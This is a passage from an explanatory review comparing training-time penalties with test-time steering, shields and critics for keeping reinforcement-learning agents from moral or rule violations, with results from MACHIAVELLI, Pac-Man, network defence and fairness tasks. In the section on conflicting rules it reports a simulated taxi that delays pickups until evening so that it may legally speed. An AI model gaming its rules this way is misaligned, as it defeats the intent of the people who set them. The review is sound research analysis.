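| Stealing | 134.4 | 87.8 | 136.6 | 48.8 |
| Trespassing | 197.3 | 91.7 | 120.5 | 28.8 |
| Unfairness | 171.7 | 103.1 | 101.6 | −1.5 |

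The two agents in each row use the same selection rule and steering strength, so the difference between them comes from the judge's advice. For deception, that difference is 19, 44, 59 and 88 points when α is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The increase is roughly linear, as one might expect when the judge makes a proportion α of the choices.

Unfairness is the exception. Its classifier was right only 67 per cent of the time, and steering had no useful effect in either direction.

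The table also supports the suspicion about the base policy. For seven of the ten acts, an agent steered towards the act committed it less often than the unsteered agent. For example, steering towards killing reduced killing from 162 to 144. Only deception, spying and stealing increased.

RL-AC does not offer this kind of control. It scored 98.4 for deception and above random play on the other nine types of violation. If a user cares mainly about one act, the steered agent is clearly better at avoiding it. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because RL-AC was trained to reduce immorality, disutility and power-seeking all at once, and nobody trained a version to avoid deception alone.

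The targeted reductions also meant that the agents earned fewer points. With α at 0.8, they earned 13.0 per cent of the points, only one percentage point more than random play. With α at 0.2, they earned 19.2 per cent, but the agent meant to reduce deception still scored 92.5 for deception.

The paper gives two sets of scores for physical harm. The main results list 85.2 with α at 0.5 and 61.9 with α at 1, but the table of significance tests lists 104 and 91. The two tables agree on every other attribute. The lower pair is more likely to be right, because 85.2 falls between the scores of 89.8 and 81.8 for the agents with α at 0.4 and 0.6. Steering reduces physical harm in both sets, but by very different amounts.

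### Avoiding one harm can increase another

Cutting deception by 30 per cent relative to random play does little to reduce an agent's total wrongdoing if the agent does something else wrong instead. Mujtaba and colleagues examined this in the results of the oracle and the steered agents, using Spearman correlations, which measure whether two scores tend to rise and fall together.

Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. This is partly because every killing also counts as physical harm. Steering an agent away from one of these will probably reduce the others.

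Deception and spying moved in the opposite direction from killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and power-seeking. The researchers think this reflects the choices that the game writers gave players. A scene may let the player either lie to a guard or kill him, so an agent steered away from killing lies more often. These negative correlations were stronger among the agents steered towards violations. Correlations were no weaker for rare acts, such as stealing and unfairness, than for common ones.

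A designer may be quite satisfied to reduce killing even if lying increases, but the violation total can't reflect that because it ignores severity.

One remedy is to target several acts at once. Mujtaba and colleagues tried this with pairs drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm, weighting the two classifiers equally and keeping α at 0.5. Deception scored 79 when it was the only target, and 88 or 90 when the agent also steered away from a second act, depending on which act that was. Physical harm rose from 85 to between 93 and 100.

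Weaker results are expected because averaging gives each classifier only a quarter of the total influence. Deception scored 88 to 90, close to its 92.5 as the sole target with α at 0.2. Non-physical harm held up better, scoring 89 to 98, compared with 89 as the sole target.

The researchers report that steering away from both acts also lowered total violations, to 96.8. That average is hard to trust because the corresponding figure for the oracle is 99.5, even though it scored 82.3 with one target and its scores for the targeted acts were still very low. The averages may include agents steered in other directions.

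### A second comparison, in network defence

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison on MACHIAVELLI since Mujtaba and colleagues published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, comes closest to a replication. It compared the same mixture with reward shaping in a simulated computer network.

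Here the agent defends the network against an attacker. The researchers also wanted it to protect a few critical servers, such as the database server, that its ordinary reward does not cover. The priorities were confidentiality, integrity and availability, all standard goals of computer security. These goals conflict with the reward in much the same way as moral values can, though they are not moral values themselves.

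For the training-time version, the researchers added a bonus to the reward whenever the agent took an action that served the chosen priority. For the test-time version, they mixed the base policy with one that favoured such actions. They trained five agents for each condition, which makes luck in training less of a concern than in the MACHIAVELLI test. These are some of the results for confidentiality, where rewards closer to zero are better:

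| Network | Agent | Steps with a protective action (%) | Reward | Damage to critical servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 machines | Base policy | 0 | −588 | 0.61 |
| 16 machines | Steered, α = 0.5 | 53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| 16 machines | Trained, bonus of 1.5 | 53 | −658 | 0.28 |
| 16 machines | Trained, bonus of 3 | 90 | −723 | 0.27 |
| 46 machines | Base policy | 0 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| 46 machines | Steered, α = 0.5 | 51 | −3,655 | 0.31 |
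| 46 machines | Trained, bonus of 1.5 | 5 | −2,762 | 0.36 |
| 46 machines | Trained, bonus of 3 | 55 | −3,136 | 0.32 |

On the small network, training was clearly better. The agent trained with a bonus of 1.5 took protective actions exactly as often as the steered agent and prevented about the same amount of damage, but it lost 70 points of reward, while the steered agent lost about 400. This result is easier to interpret than the one on MACHIAVELLI because the two agents did about equally well on the goal and differed mainly in how much reward they lost.

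On the larger network, the agent with the smaller bonus almost stopped taking protective actions. The researchers conclude that training-time alignment collapses as networks grow, and suggest that the bonus becomes too rare or too small for the agent to learn from. Training-time alignment did collapse for availability. Even with a bonus of 3, only 6 per cent of the agent's steps were protective, and damage reached 0.48, compared with 0.14 under steering.

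The agent that took protective actions on only 5 per cent of its steps still prevented most of the damage that the steered agent prevented, so "collapse" is too strong a word for the confidentiality result. With a bonus of 3, training matched steering on both measures and lost less reward. The share of protective steps also favours steering by design, because the scores that determine which actions the steering policy prefers appear to determine which actions count as protective. With α at 0.5, about half of the steps will count as protective on a network of any size.

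To lose less reward to steering, the researchers switched it on only when needed. They kept α at 0 until the agent saw that an attacker had compromised a critical server, then set it to 1 until the problem was solved. Against the usual attacker on the small network, the reward was −970, hardly better than with α fixed at 0.5. The gain was larger against attackers that the agent had not met in training and that went straight for the critical servers. When such an attacker targeted confidentiality, the reward was −368 with switching and −442 without it. The drawback is that the agent reacts only after the attacker has got in.

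### Other results on MACHIAVELLI

Other studies on the benchmark have used language models as agents but have not compared training and steering on the same agent. *Representation Engineering* (2023) altered the internal representations of Llama 2 chat models and tested them on all 30 test games. Immorality and power scores rose or fell depending on the direction of the change. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), training three language models to value achievement less lowered each model's total violation score, while training them to value power less had mixed effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) left the model unchanged and penalised a Claude agent's choices as it played one of the games. This cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with almost no change in reward.

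## Can steering without retraining take later consequences into account?

In Mujtaba and colleagues' experiments on MACHIAVELLI, the judge scored only the choices in the current scene. But a harmless choice can lead to a scene where every option is wrong, and steering is then too late to help. This is the main theoretical objection to test-time methods, although it applies only when the judge scores one step at a time.

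### A choice between two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. It gets 10 points for taking the left door, which leads to a room where every action breaks a rule. It gets 6 points for taking the right door, which leads to a room with a harmless way out. Walking through either door doesn't itself break a rule.

A filter allows both doors, so the agent goes left for the extra 4 points and then has to break a rule. Mixing the agent's policy with a judge's does only slightly better. The agent's softmax policy gives the left door a probability of 98 per cent, and a judge that rates the doors equally gives it 50 per cent. The agent therefore still goes left 74 per cent of the time when the judge's weight, α, is 0.5, and half the time when α is 1.

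Now suppose the designer trains the agent with a penalty of 20 for breaking a rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the left door is:

10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8

The right door is still worth 6, so the agent goes right.

This works only if the violation comes soon enough. If it comes k steps after the door, the left door is worth 10 − 20 × 0.9ᵏ. That is 5.9 for a delay of 15 steps, so the agent still goes right, but 6.3 for a delay of 16 steps, so the agent goes left. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) therefore recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations in tasks that have a definite end, so that distant violations count in full.

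Some training-time penalties fail the test too. If the penalty affects only which action the agent chooses, as it probably did in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the stored value of the left door stays at 10 and the agent goes left.

### How a filter can lead to violations

Neufeld (2024) gives a more realistic example in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. A self-driving car has planned a route along a private road that it has no right to use. A filter stops the car at the entrance, so the car has to turn round and find another way. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. Neufeld calls this *normative deadlock*, when every available action breaks a rule. If the car had taken the rules into account when planning, it could have chosen a different route from the start.

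Deadlock also explains most of the filter's failures in Pac-Man, where nearly all the remaining violations happened after edible ghosts had trapped the agent.

### The travelling merchant

Neufeld studied deadlock in a version of the merchant game used to test restraining bolts. Every move must bring the merchant closer to the market, so it can't turn back. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight them, try to escape (which often fails) or negotiate by giving up its goods.

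The merchant must follow two "pacifist" rules. It must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate. The second rule is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises only after the agent has broken another duty. A well-known example from philosophy is that you must not kill, but if you do, you must kill gently.

The merchant has to cross one dangerous area on the map, and should negotiate there. It should stay out of a second dangerous area, which is avoidable but profitable to cross.

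| Method | In the unavoidable area | At the optional area |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Fights | Enters |
| Supervisor at test time | Negotiates | Stays out |
| Norm-guided training | Fights | Stays out |
| Norm-guided training with violation counting | Negotiates | Stays out |

The supervisor, the theorem-proving filter from the Pac-Man experiments, had already produced the correct behaviour in earlier work. On this map it did not have to account for later consequences, because it could stop the merchant from entering the optional area once the merchant reached it.

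Norm-guided training got one decision wrong because it gives a penalty of 1 whenever an action breaks any rules, no matter how many. In the unavoidable area, the merchant breaks the first rule whatever it does, so fighting and negotiating have the same ethical Q-value. The merchant then chooses by task reward, which is higher for fighting because it keeps its goods.

Neufeld's solution, *violation counting*, uses the theorem prover to count how many rules each action breaks. Fighting breaks two and negotiating breaks one. The agent then chooses in three steps:

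1. It keeps the actions with the highest ethical Q-value, which covers future violations as well as present ones.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest rules now.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest task Q-value.

The order of the merchant's priorities matters, as Neufeld showed on a map with four dangerous areas. Entering the second area voluntarily would be the merchant's last violation, while staying out would force it to cross two more areas later. The trained merchant entered the second area and negotiated there. A filter that checks one step at a time would have kept it out and so caused an extra violation. The merchant would also have stayed out if it had put the count of present violations first.

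Discounting could reverse this result. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps away have a combined weight of 0.96, less than the weight of 1 for a violation now, so the merchant would stay out of the second area and commit both violations later.

Violation counting has other limits. The ethical Q-value counts the steps on which the agent breaks a rule, not the rules it breaks, so one step that breaks five rules scores better than two steps that break one each. The count itself only settles ties, and ties are rare when a neural network estimates the Q-values. Neufeld also illustrates each training method with one learned route, not violation rates over many runs. The study therefore shows that these problems can occur and that counting can solve one of them, but not how common the problems are.

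To avoid running the theorem prover at every step, Neufeld also computed the violation counts in advance for every combination of action and relevant facts. This took 484 milliseconds and cut the time for 500 training episodes from 733 to 3 milliseconds. The stored counts still cover only one step, so they don't help the judge account for later consequences.

### Learning what to do after a violation

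Agents based on neural networks can also learn contrary-to-duty obligations. In Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that the agent must stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The agent also had to follow the conflicting "hungry" and "vegan" rules, so the ideal was to eat one ghost and then stop. The agent trained with PPO ate 1.1 ghosts per game and broke the new rule 0.003 times per game, and the one trained with DQN never broke it. Agents trained without rules broke it about 3.4 times per game.

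With the duty to stop, DQN also broke the hungry rule in 12 per cent of its games instead of 41, and won 77 per cent instead of 18. It ate 0.86 ghosts per game instead of 0.09, closer to the ideal of one. An extra rule shouldn't make the game easier, so the most likely explanation is that the search happened to find better penalties this time.

This duty requires little foresight because the penalty comes immediately after the mistake. Training can teach an agent about later consequences only if the agent connects them to the earlier action. The agents learning from images failed to do this when the hungry and vegan rules conflicted.

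### What if the rules conflict?

Alcaraz argues that an agent under a supervisor may also choose badly once it is in deadlock, where every option breaks a rule. Its base policy has learned to predict rewards but not violations, so the agent cannot estimate which option will lead to further violations. It may choose the option that breaks the fewest rules now and end up breaking more later. Sometimes it is better to commit a violation immediately, as on the map with four dangerous areas.

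Another difference is that during training, the judge can score an action by its outcome, while a supervisor has to decide before the agent acts. Alcaraz warns that if the supervisor never learns from outcomes, the agent may do what seems right instead of what turns out to be right.

Foresight can also help an agent get around the rules. In one of Alcaraz's simulations, a taxi was allowed to break the speed limit if it was carrying a passenger in the evening. The taxi lost no reward by waiting before a pickup, so it learned to delay the pickup until evening, when it could speed. It earned the maximum reward without any violations. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because there is no violation to punish.

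### Looking ahead with a model

A test-time method can avoid the left door if it has a model of what lies behind it. A *shield* uses such a model to work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and then blocks them. In a simple version, the calculation runs backwards:

1. Mark every state in which all actions break a rule. In the example, this is the room on the left.
2. Block every action that leads to a marked state, which here means the left door.
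3. If this leaves another state with no permitted action, mark that state too, and repeat until nothing changes.

The agent then goes right without retraining. If outcomes depend on chance, the designer can cap the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Neufeld explains that a shield requires an abstract model of the environment and safety rules written in temporal logic. The model can leave out many details, but it must include the link between the door and the room. A strict shield also works only if a safe route exists. Every route to the merchant's market crosses a dangerous area, so the shield would mark the starting point as unsafe and block every move. To help the merchant, it would need a way to rank violations.

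Adam and Eiter's *policy fixes* (2025) use a planner instead. As Neufeld and colleagues describe the method, the planner looks for the smallest change to the policy's decisions that makes the agent comply. The method needs an abstract model of the environment and can handle only *maintenance obligations*, which require something to remain true for a period, as a ban on eating ghosts does. It can't handle the hungry rule, which requires the agent to do something before a deadline.

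In the Pac-Man test of the vegan rule, agents with policy fixes won 88 per cent of their games and ate 0.19 ghosts per game, more than agents trained with penalties. Assuming the base agents ate as many ghosts as agents trained without rules, the fixes still prevented roughly 95 per cent of violations.

The one-step filter had only 0.04 violations per game in its own Pac-Man test, but that test used a larger maze, which made ghosts easier to avoid. The numbers therefore don't show that looking ahead is worse than checking one move at a time.

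When the rules allowed blue ghosts, agents with policy fixes won 74 per cent of their games. OFTEN-DeepRL, a related method that builds the fixes into the policy itself, won 88 per cent and had slightly fewer violations. Both methods plan with a model, so the difference suggests that an agent benefits from learning to act under the rules, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

### Looking ahead with a learned critic

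A critic doesn't need a model because it learns about later consequences from recordings. In the two-door example, a critic that assigns −20 to the violation would give the left door a long-run ethical value of −18. Adding this to the 10 points gives −8, the same value that training with a penalty produces. With β at 1, a reweighted policy would choose the left door only about one time in a million.

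The critic's estimate is correct here because the agent can't avoid the violation once it is in the room. If there were a way out that the base policy never took, the critic would overestimate the danger, as it did with picking up the lizard.

Like the fairness critic QFair, any such critic needs recordings of the base policy with a score for every step. The agent also needs the base policy's action probabilities or action scores while it runs.

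Siddique and colleagues tested QFair in three simulations, using the algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C (which learns a policy and a value estimate together). For each algorithm, they compared an agent trained for total reward, the same agent steered by QFair, and an agent trained directly for fairness. They measured inequality with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their results fit a scale from 0, where all beneficiaries get the same, to 1, where one gets everything.

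Steering worked very well in the species conservation task. The agent could introduce sea otters, control their numbers, reduce poaching, do both of the last two at once, or do nothing. Otters eat abalone, so helping one species can later harm the other. Compared with all the other methods, steering led to the lowest inequality and kept the smaller population largest, while total reward remained competitive. The steered agents' welfare scores often matched or exceeded those of agents trained for fairness. Full training could in principle find any policy that steering can produce, so where steering scored higher, the fairness training had probably not found the best policy.

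The other two simulations gave mixed results. In Four-Room, the agent collects three kinds of resource in a maze. In Harvest–Regrow, it gathers four crops that differ in value and in how quickly they grow back.

| Simulation and algorithm | Inequality, base policy | Inequality, steered | Inequality, trained for fairness | Reward, base policy | Reward, steered | Reward, trained for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
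| Four-Room, PPO | 0.873 | 0.639 | 0.294 | 290 | 296 | 280 |
| Four-Room, A2C | 0.658 | 0.565 | 0.510 | 281 | 269 | 257 |
| Four-Room, DQN | 0.750 | 0.584 | 0.673 | 286 | 287 | 286 |
| Harvest–Regrow, PPO | 0.9997 | 0.880 | 0.278 | 700 | 804 | 483 |
| Harvest–Regrow, A2C | 0.9995 | 0.919 | 0.9996 | 600 | 695 | 614 |
| Harvest–Regrow, DQN | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.873 | 530 | 639 | 619 |

Steering reduced inequality in every case, but with PPO it closed only 40 per cent of the gap with fairness training in Four-Room and 17 per cent in Harvest–Regrow. In Harvest–Regrow, the steered PPO agent still got about 90 per cent of its reward from one crop. Its least-harvested crop brought in 0.03 points, compared with 52 for the agent trained for fairness. However, the fairness-trained agent earned a much lower total, 483 against 804.

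Siddique and colleagues write that in Harvest–Regrow, their steered agents produced lower inequality than agents trained for fairness, with comparable welfare. Their figures show lower inequality only with A2C, where fairness training had no effect on inequality. With DQN, fairness training produced the more even result, but that result varied a lot between runs, and they used only five random seeds.

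In Harvest–Regrow, steering also increased the total reward with all three algorithms, so the base policies were not very good at their own task. Perhaps the steered agents gathered a second crop while the first grew back.

The gains in Harvest–Regrow may be small partly because QFair's estimates are based on the agent mostly continuing to act as before. Suppose a neglected crop is five steps away, and the recorded policy has only a 5 per cent chance of taking each step towards it. After the first step, the chance of completing the other four is about 6 in a million. The critic therefore assigns almost no credit to the first step, although an agent that kept going would reach the crop. An agent trained for fairness can learn the whole route, because its policy changes along with the estimates.

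It is also unclear how much of QFair's success comes from foresight. Siddique and colleagues did not compare it with a steered agent whose critic estimated only the immediate change in welfare. Such an agent might do nearly as well in some of these tasks, since favouring whoever is behind is often a good rule.

### Does it matter when the steering happens?

In the two-door example, the agent's choice of door depends on the judge's horizon. With a one-step penalty on its choices, the agent goes left, whether the designer adds the penalty during or after training. With a shield or an accurate critic, it goes right without retraining.

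The timing matters more for what the agent does next. In their earlier Pac-Man experiment, Neufeld and colleagues banned power pellets. Ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a pellet, so the ban in effect made the filter account for a later consequence. The agent stopped eating ghosts, but it lost most of its games because its old policy kept directing it toward the forbidden cells.

The self-driving car could have the same problem. A shield could keep it out of the one-way street, but if its policy still favoured the private road, it might circle the area instead of finding a good detour. Training a new critic on recordings of the steered agent would reduce this, but each round adds back some of the training work that steering was meant to avoid.

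## What does each approach cost to train, run and change?

A training-time method does most of its computation before the agent is in use, and needs more each time the designer changes the agent's values. A test-time method takes less computation to set up and change, but adds a little to every decision. Which method uses less in total depends mainly on how many sets of values the designer needs and how long the agents will be in use.

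### A simple account

Suppose a designer has E environments and wants agents that can follow V different sets of values in each. Training one agent takes T hours. A training-time method needs a separate agent for every combination, so its cost is:

E × V × T

A test-time method needs one base agent per environment and one judge per set of values. If each judge takes J hours to train, each decision takes an extra time c, and the agents make N decisions in total, the cost is:

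E × T + V × J + c × N

The two are equal when:

N = [ E × (V − 1) × T − V × J ] / c

For ten games and five sets of values, training takes 50 runs, while steering takes 10 runs and 5 judges. If an agent takes 5 hours to train and a judge takes 1 hour, training takes 250 hours in total and preparing to steer takes 55. If consulting the judge adds 0.05 seconds to a decision, the 195 hours saved equal the time added by about 14 million steered decisions, or 280,000 for each combination of game and values. At 100 decisions per playthrough, that is 2,800 playthroughs per combination, whereas Mujtaba and colleagues needed only ten per agent.

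If the agent needs only one set of values, steering saves no training runs, so training uses less total compute from the agent's first decision onward. This doesn't hold if a base agent already exists, because steering then needs no new training runs.

This comparison slightly favours training because it leaves out the judges that training-time methods usually also need and consult at every training step. Over 50,000 steps, a judge that takes 0.05 seconds adds about 42 minutes to each run. Including this time and the training of the judges for both approaches moves the break-even point to about 17 million decisions. If a training-time penalty has to stay on after training, as it probably did in the 2021 Jiminy Cricket experiment, there is no break-even point, because the method then needs as much computation per decision as steering.

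The break-even point comes much sooner when test-time steering is slow, as in image generation. In *HyperAlign*, Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) spent 8 GPU hours training a small network to adjust an image generator towards human preferences. Each image then took 5 seconds, compared with 162 seconds for DyMO, which does all its steering at test time. The time saved therefore equals the training time after 183 images.

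### What an agent and a judge cost

Mujtaba and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card and report that each agent took several hours to train on each game. They don't report how long the judges took to train or how much time the judges added to each decision, so the figures for J and c above are guesses.

Training the judges probably took little compute. Each of the fifteen classifiers went through its training examples five times in batches of eight. The killing classifier had about 100 harmful examples and as many harmless ones, so it needed only about 125 updates, which should take minutes. The same classifiers were then used in all ten test games.

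The advantage of steering is that the judge can be replaced without training a new agent. Both approaches can reuse a ready-made judge, and RL-AC, the agent trained with harm penalties, did so on every game.

The account also leaves out the cost of labels. MACHIAVELLI came with labels for every kind of harm the researchers wanted agents to avoid. A designer who cares about something else, such as cruelty to animals, would first have to pay people to label examples of it, whether the judge is used during training or at test time.

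### A critic needs training in each environment

Unlike a classifier, which judges the current text and can be reused in a new game, a critic must be trained for each game because it estimates what will happen later in a particular environment under a particular base policy. With one critic for each combination of game and values, ten games and five sets of values require 50 critics. If each takes half an hour to train, preparing to steer takes 75 hours instead of 55, still much less than 250.

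Critics take fewer resources to train than agents because they can learn from recordings, as the fairness critic QFair does. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides the work between an agent and a critic. It trains the agent to imitate recorded behaviour, then freezes it. A separately trained critic ranks the agent's proposed actions only when the agent is in use. Collecting the recordings and scoring them for harm takes additional resources.

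Some agents come with a critic that can be reused without further training. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) take the critic from the same saved file as the trained policy and use it to decide, at each step, whether to follow that policy or a reliable but less efficient controller. Such a critic estimates only the reward the agent was trained on, so it won't account for harm if that reward didn't.

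### How much does steering slow an agent down?

Recent measurements, mostly from robots and language models, show that the resources needed at run time vary widely. None of the measurements involves a moral judge steering a game-playing agent.

*Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) timed small steering networks added to a robot's policy in two tasks. *QPILOTS* (2026) compared using a critic to steer a large robot policy with sampling several actions and picking the best. Without steering, each of the policy's decisions took 112.7 milliseconds. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) steered language models towards safer answers by mixing in another model's predictions.

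| System | Time added by steering |
|---|---|
| Simulated control, Malaniya and colleagues | Under 0.2 ms per step |
| Robot placing an orange, *Beyond Action Residuals* | 1.36 ms, or 4.8% of the total |
| Robot inserting bills, *Beyond Action Residuals* | 0.52 ms, or 1.4% of the total |
| Large robot policy with a critic, *QPILOTS* | 4% |
| The same policy, picking the best of several actions | 14% to 44% |
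| Language model, cheaper setting, *ALIGNBEAM* | About 100% |
| Language model, default setting, *ALIGNBEAM* | 360% to 560% |

The extra compute depends on how large the added model is compared with the agent and how often it runs. A small critic adds almost no compute to a large robot policy, but running other large models alongside a language model multiplies its running time. The lower-compute setting of *ALIGNBEAM* kept about 80 per cent of the safety benefit.

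The MACHIAVELLI agents are probably somewhere in between. The base agent already runs a large language model, DeBERTa, to process the choices, and the judge uses a lighter one. But each of the fifteen kinds of harm has its own classifier, which must run on every choice, so a decision with four choices takes 60 classifier runs. If one classifier adds 0.05 seconds, fifteen running in turn add 0.75, and the break-even point falls from 14 million decisions to about 940,000.

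A delay can matter even when a method uses little computation overall. In the orange task, the robot's decisions took 28 milliseconds on average, and the limit was 33. A judge that added 10 milliseconds would be too slow, even if it saved many training runs.

### Computing the judge's answers in advance

If the same situations keep coming up, the designer can compute the judge's answers once and store them. Neufeld did this for the merchant game and calls the table of violation counts a *normative filter*. It has one entry for each pairing of an action with a combination of the facts mentioned in the rules. For the two pacifist rules, those facts are whether the merchant is in a dangerous area and whether bandits are attacking. Situations that differ only in other facts, such as whether there is a tree to the north, share entries. The same table can supply penalties during training or remove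 forbidden actions afterwards.

Using the table cut training time by 99.5 per cent, whether the agent trained for 500 episodes or 3,000. The table took 484 milliseconds to build and saved about 1.5 milliseconds per episode, so the time saved matched the time spent building it after about 330 episodes.

These times are hard to reconcile. Two facts have four combinations, and the merchant has about nine actions, so building the table should take around 36 runs of the prover. At 484 milliseconds in total, each run would take about 13 milliseconds. Yet a whole training episode, with the prover running at every step, supposedly took 1.5 milliseconds. The training times may be in seconds, in which case the table saved more time in the first episode than it took to build. Or starting the prover may have taken most of the 484 milliseconds.

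The table doubles in size with each fact the rules mention. At 13 milliseconds per entry, a table for 20 facts would take about a day and a half to compute, and one for 30 would take about four years. Neufeld suggests leaving out combinations of facts that can't occur. A program could also compute each entry only when the agent first needs it, then store the answer.

The same trick could work for the MACHIAVELLI judges. If a game always shows the same text for a given scene, a classifier needs to score each choice only once. At 0.05 seconds per scene, scoring a game with 2,000 scenes would take less than two minutes. After that, steering the agent would take almost no extra computation, however long it played. This wouldn't work for a robot or a conversation, where situations rarely repeat exactly.

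### Three kinds of flexibility

A user may want to change how strongly the agent's values affect its behaviour, change which values count, or move the agent to a new environment. A method that makes one of these changes easy can make another difficult.

| Method | Change the strength | Change which values count | Move to a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Train again | Train again | Train again |
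| Separate Q-value for each value | Reweight, with some loss of accuracy | Switch learned values on or off; train again for new ones | Train again |
| Mixture with classifiers | Immediate | Immediate if a classifier exists | New base agent, same classifiers |
| Filter with written rules | Not adjustable | Edit the rules | New base agent and a new program to turn scenes into facts |
| Reweighting with a critic | Immediate | New critic, unless it covers several values | New base agent and new critic |

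Separate Q-values offer some of the flexibility of steering. According to AIhub, restraining bolts, which penalise rule violations during training, originally required retraining whenever the rules changed, but a later version with ranked rules can deactivate and reactivate individual rules. The stored Q-values still depend on how the agent expected to behave when it learned them, so if a user drops a rule, the agent may not make full use of its new freedom. A designer can also train a single policy that takes the strength of each value as an input, which replaces many training runs with one longer run.

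A critic or judge can also take the user's priorities as an input. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) steered simulated robots with a network that took three numbers from the user, the weights on speed, saving effort and staying upright. They trained the network once and could then change these weights without retraining it, but it could not account for a fourth priority that was missing from its training data.

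An agent whose goal is easy to change may still pursue the new goal badly. Hossain and colleagues tested twelve combinations of task and priorities, choosing the best strength for each method. Steering helped in four, made no clear difference in five and did harm in three. In all three harmful cases, the new priority was speed, but the robots were already close to their top speed and steering made them unstable. In a separate maze task, neither the base agent nor any steered version ever reached the goal. The same limit would apply to a moral judge used with an agent that had never learned a workable honest strategy.

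Hossain and colleagues also point out that some organisations can't retrain an agent, because they no longer have access to the data or because any change to the policy requires new approval. Steering doesn't change the policy, but it does change what the agent does, so a careful regulator would want to test the steered agent too.

Before changing an agent's values, a designer has to find out what went wrong. Neufeld notes that a rule-based filter can record each violation, along with the rules and the available actions, without extra computation. A trained agent's Q-values don't show which rule lowered them. If the rules are wrong, the designer has to correct them and retrain that agent from scratch.

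### Penalties and weights have to be searched for

One training run per combination is enough only if the designer already knows how large the penalties should be. In the recent Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues trained 500 agents for each set of rules to find good penalties. The longest runs, of 20 million steps, took about 5 hours each on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2,500 core hours. That is more than three months on a single core, though the runs can be spread over many cores. The simple ban on eating ghosts needed only an eighth as many steps, which would reduce the search to about 310 core hours.

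The search must start again when the rules change, because a new rule can change the penalty an old one needs. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger rule sets to need only modestly more trials, but have not tested this.

Changing only the priority between existing rules takes much less computation. The researchers could use a new priority to rescore every candidate they had already tested, without training anything. A designer who had kept those agents could then switch to whichever one scored best. This gives a training-time method some of the flexibility of an adjustable strength, but only within the range of penalties already tried.

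With steering, the designer also has to choose a strength, but can test each one by having the same agent play. The equal-weight mixture that Mujtaba and colleagues used dilutes each value when there are many. Switching to unequal weights would be easy and require no retraining, but the weights would still have to share the same total. With ten classifiers and α at 0.5, if the one for killing received half of the judge's weight, the other nine would each contribute less than 3 per cent to the agent's choices.

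Penalties don't have this problem, because they add up. An agent can lose 10 points for killing and another 5 for lying, and a further penalty for stealing doesn't reduce either. Reweighting also avoids it, because each kind of harm adds its own term to the exponent. The problem therefore comes from averaging the judges rather than from steering after training.

### Is test-time steering "scalable"?

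Mujtaba and colleagues call their method scalable, in contrast to methods that require retraining. This is a fair description of how it handles new values. Their main tables cover fifteen targets, four steering strengths and two directions in each of ten games, or 1,200 combinations. They produced all of these from ten base agents, which took 50 hours to train at 5 hours each. Training a separate agent for each combination would have taken about 6,000 hours.

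The description doesn't fit new games, because each one needed its own base agent. Training time is also why the researchers used only ten of the 30 test games. Training base agents for all 134 games in the benchmark would take about 670 hours, or four weeks on one graphics card, before any steering began. Adding a game requires one training run for a test-time method and V runs for a training-time method, one for each set of values. If the designer wants only one set of values, both methods need one run per game, so the test-time method scales no better.

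The classifiers work on games they weren't trained on, which is an advantage when a new game is added, but the agent can't learn how to play the game from them.

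## What happens when the judge of right and wrong makes mistakes?

In both training-time and test-time methods, the judge can flag a harmless act (a *false alarm*) or let a harmful one pass (a *missed harm*). Missed harms are more dangerous during training than at test time, because an agent that is still learning can discover which harmful acts the judge overlooks and repeat them.

### Why most of the judge's flags are wrong

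Mujtaba and colleagues report three scores for the classifiers that steered their MACHIAVELLI agents. *Accuracy*, the share of all choices that a classifier labels correctly, averaged 88.8 per cent. *Recall*, the share of harmful choices that it flags, averaged 89.6 per cent. But *F1* averaged only 24.4 per cent. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are right. The researchers do not list precision, but it follows from the other two scores:

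F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

The killing classifier has a recall of 0.942 and an F1 of 0.203, which gives a precision of 0.203 × 0.942 / (1.884 − 0.203) = 0.114, so only about 11 per cent of its flags are correct. Across all fifteen classifiers, precision averages about 15 per cent.

Precision is low because killing is rare. The published scores imply that about one choice in 100 involves killing and that the classifier wrongly flags 7.5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 choices, it would catch 94 of the 100 killings but also flag about 740 of the 9,900 other choices. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would catch no killings but still be right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for this one.

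If half of all choices involved killing, 93 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Mujtaba and colleagues trained it on that even split, but the proportion in the games is very different. In this table, recall comes from their paper and the other columns are calculated from their scores.

| Act | Recall (%) | Choices that involve the act (%) | Other choices wrongly flagged (%) | Flags that are right (%) |
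|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 96 | 4.0 | 5 | 45 |
| Deception | 85 | 4.2 | 9 | 29 |
| Killing | 94 | 1.0 | 8 | 11 |
| Stealing | 98 | 0.6 | 8 | 6 |
| Unfairness | 67 | 0.7 | 33 | 1 |

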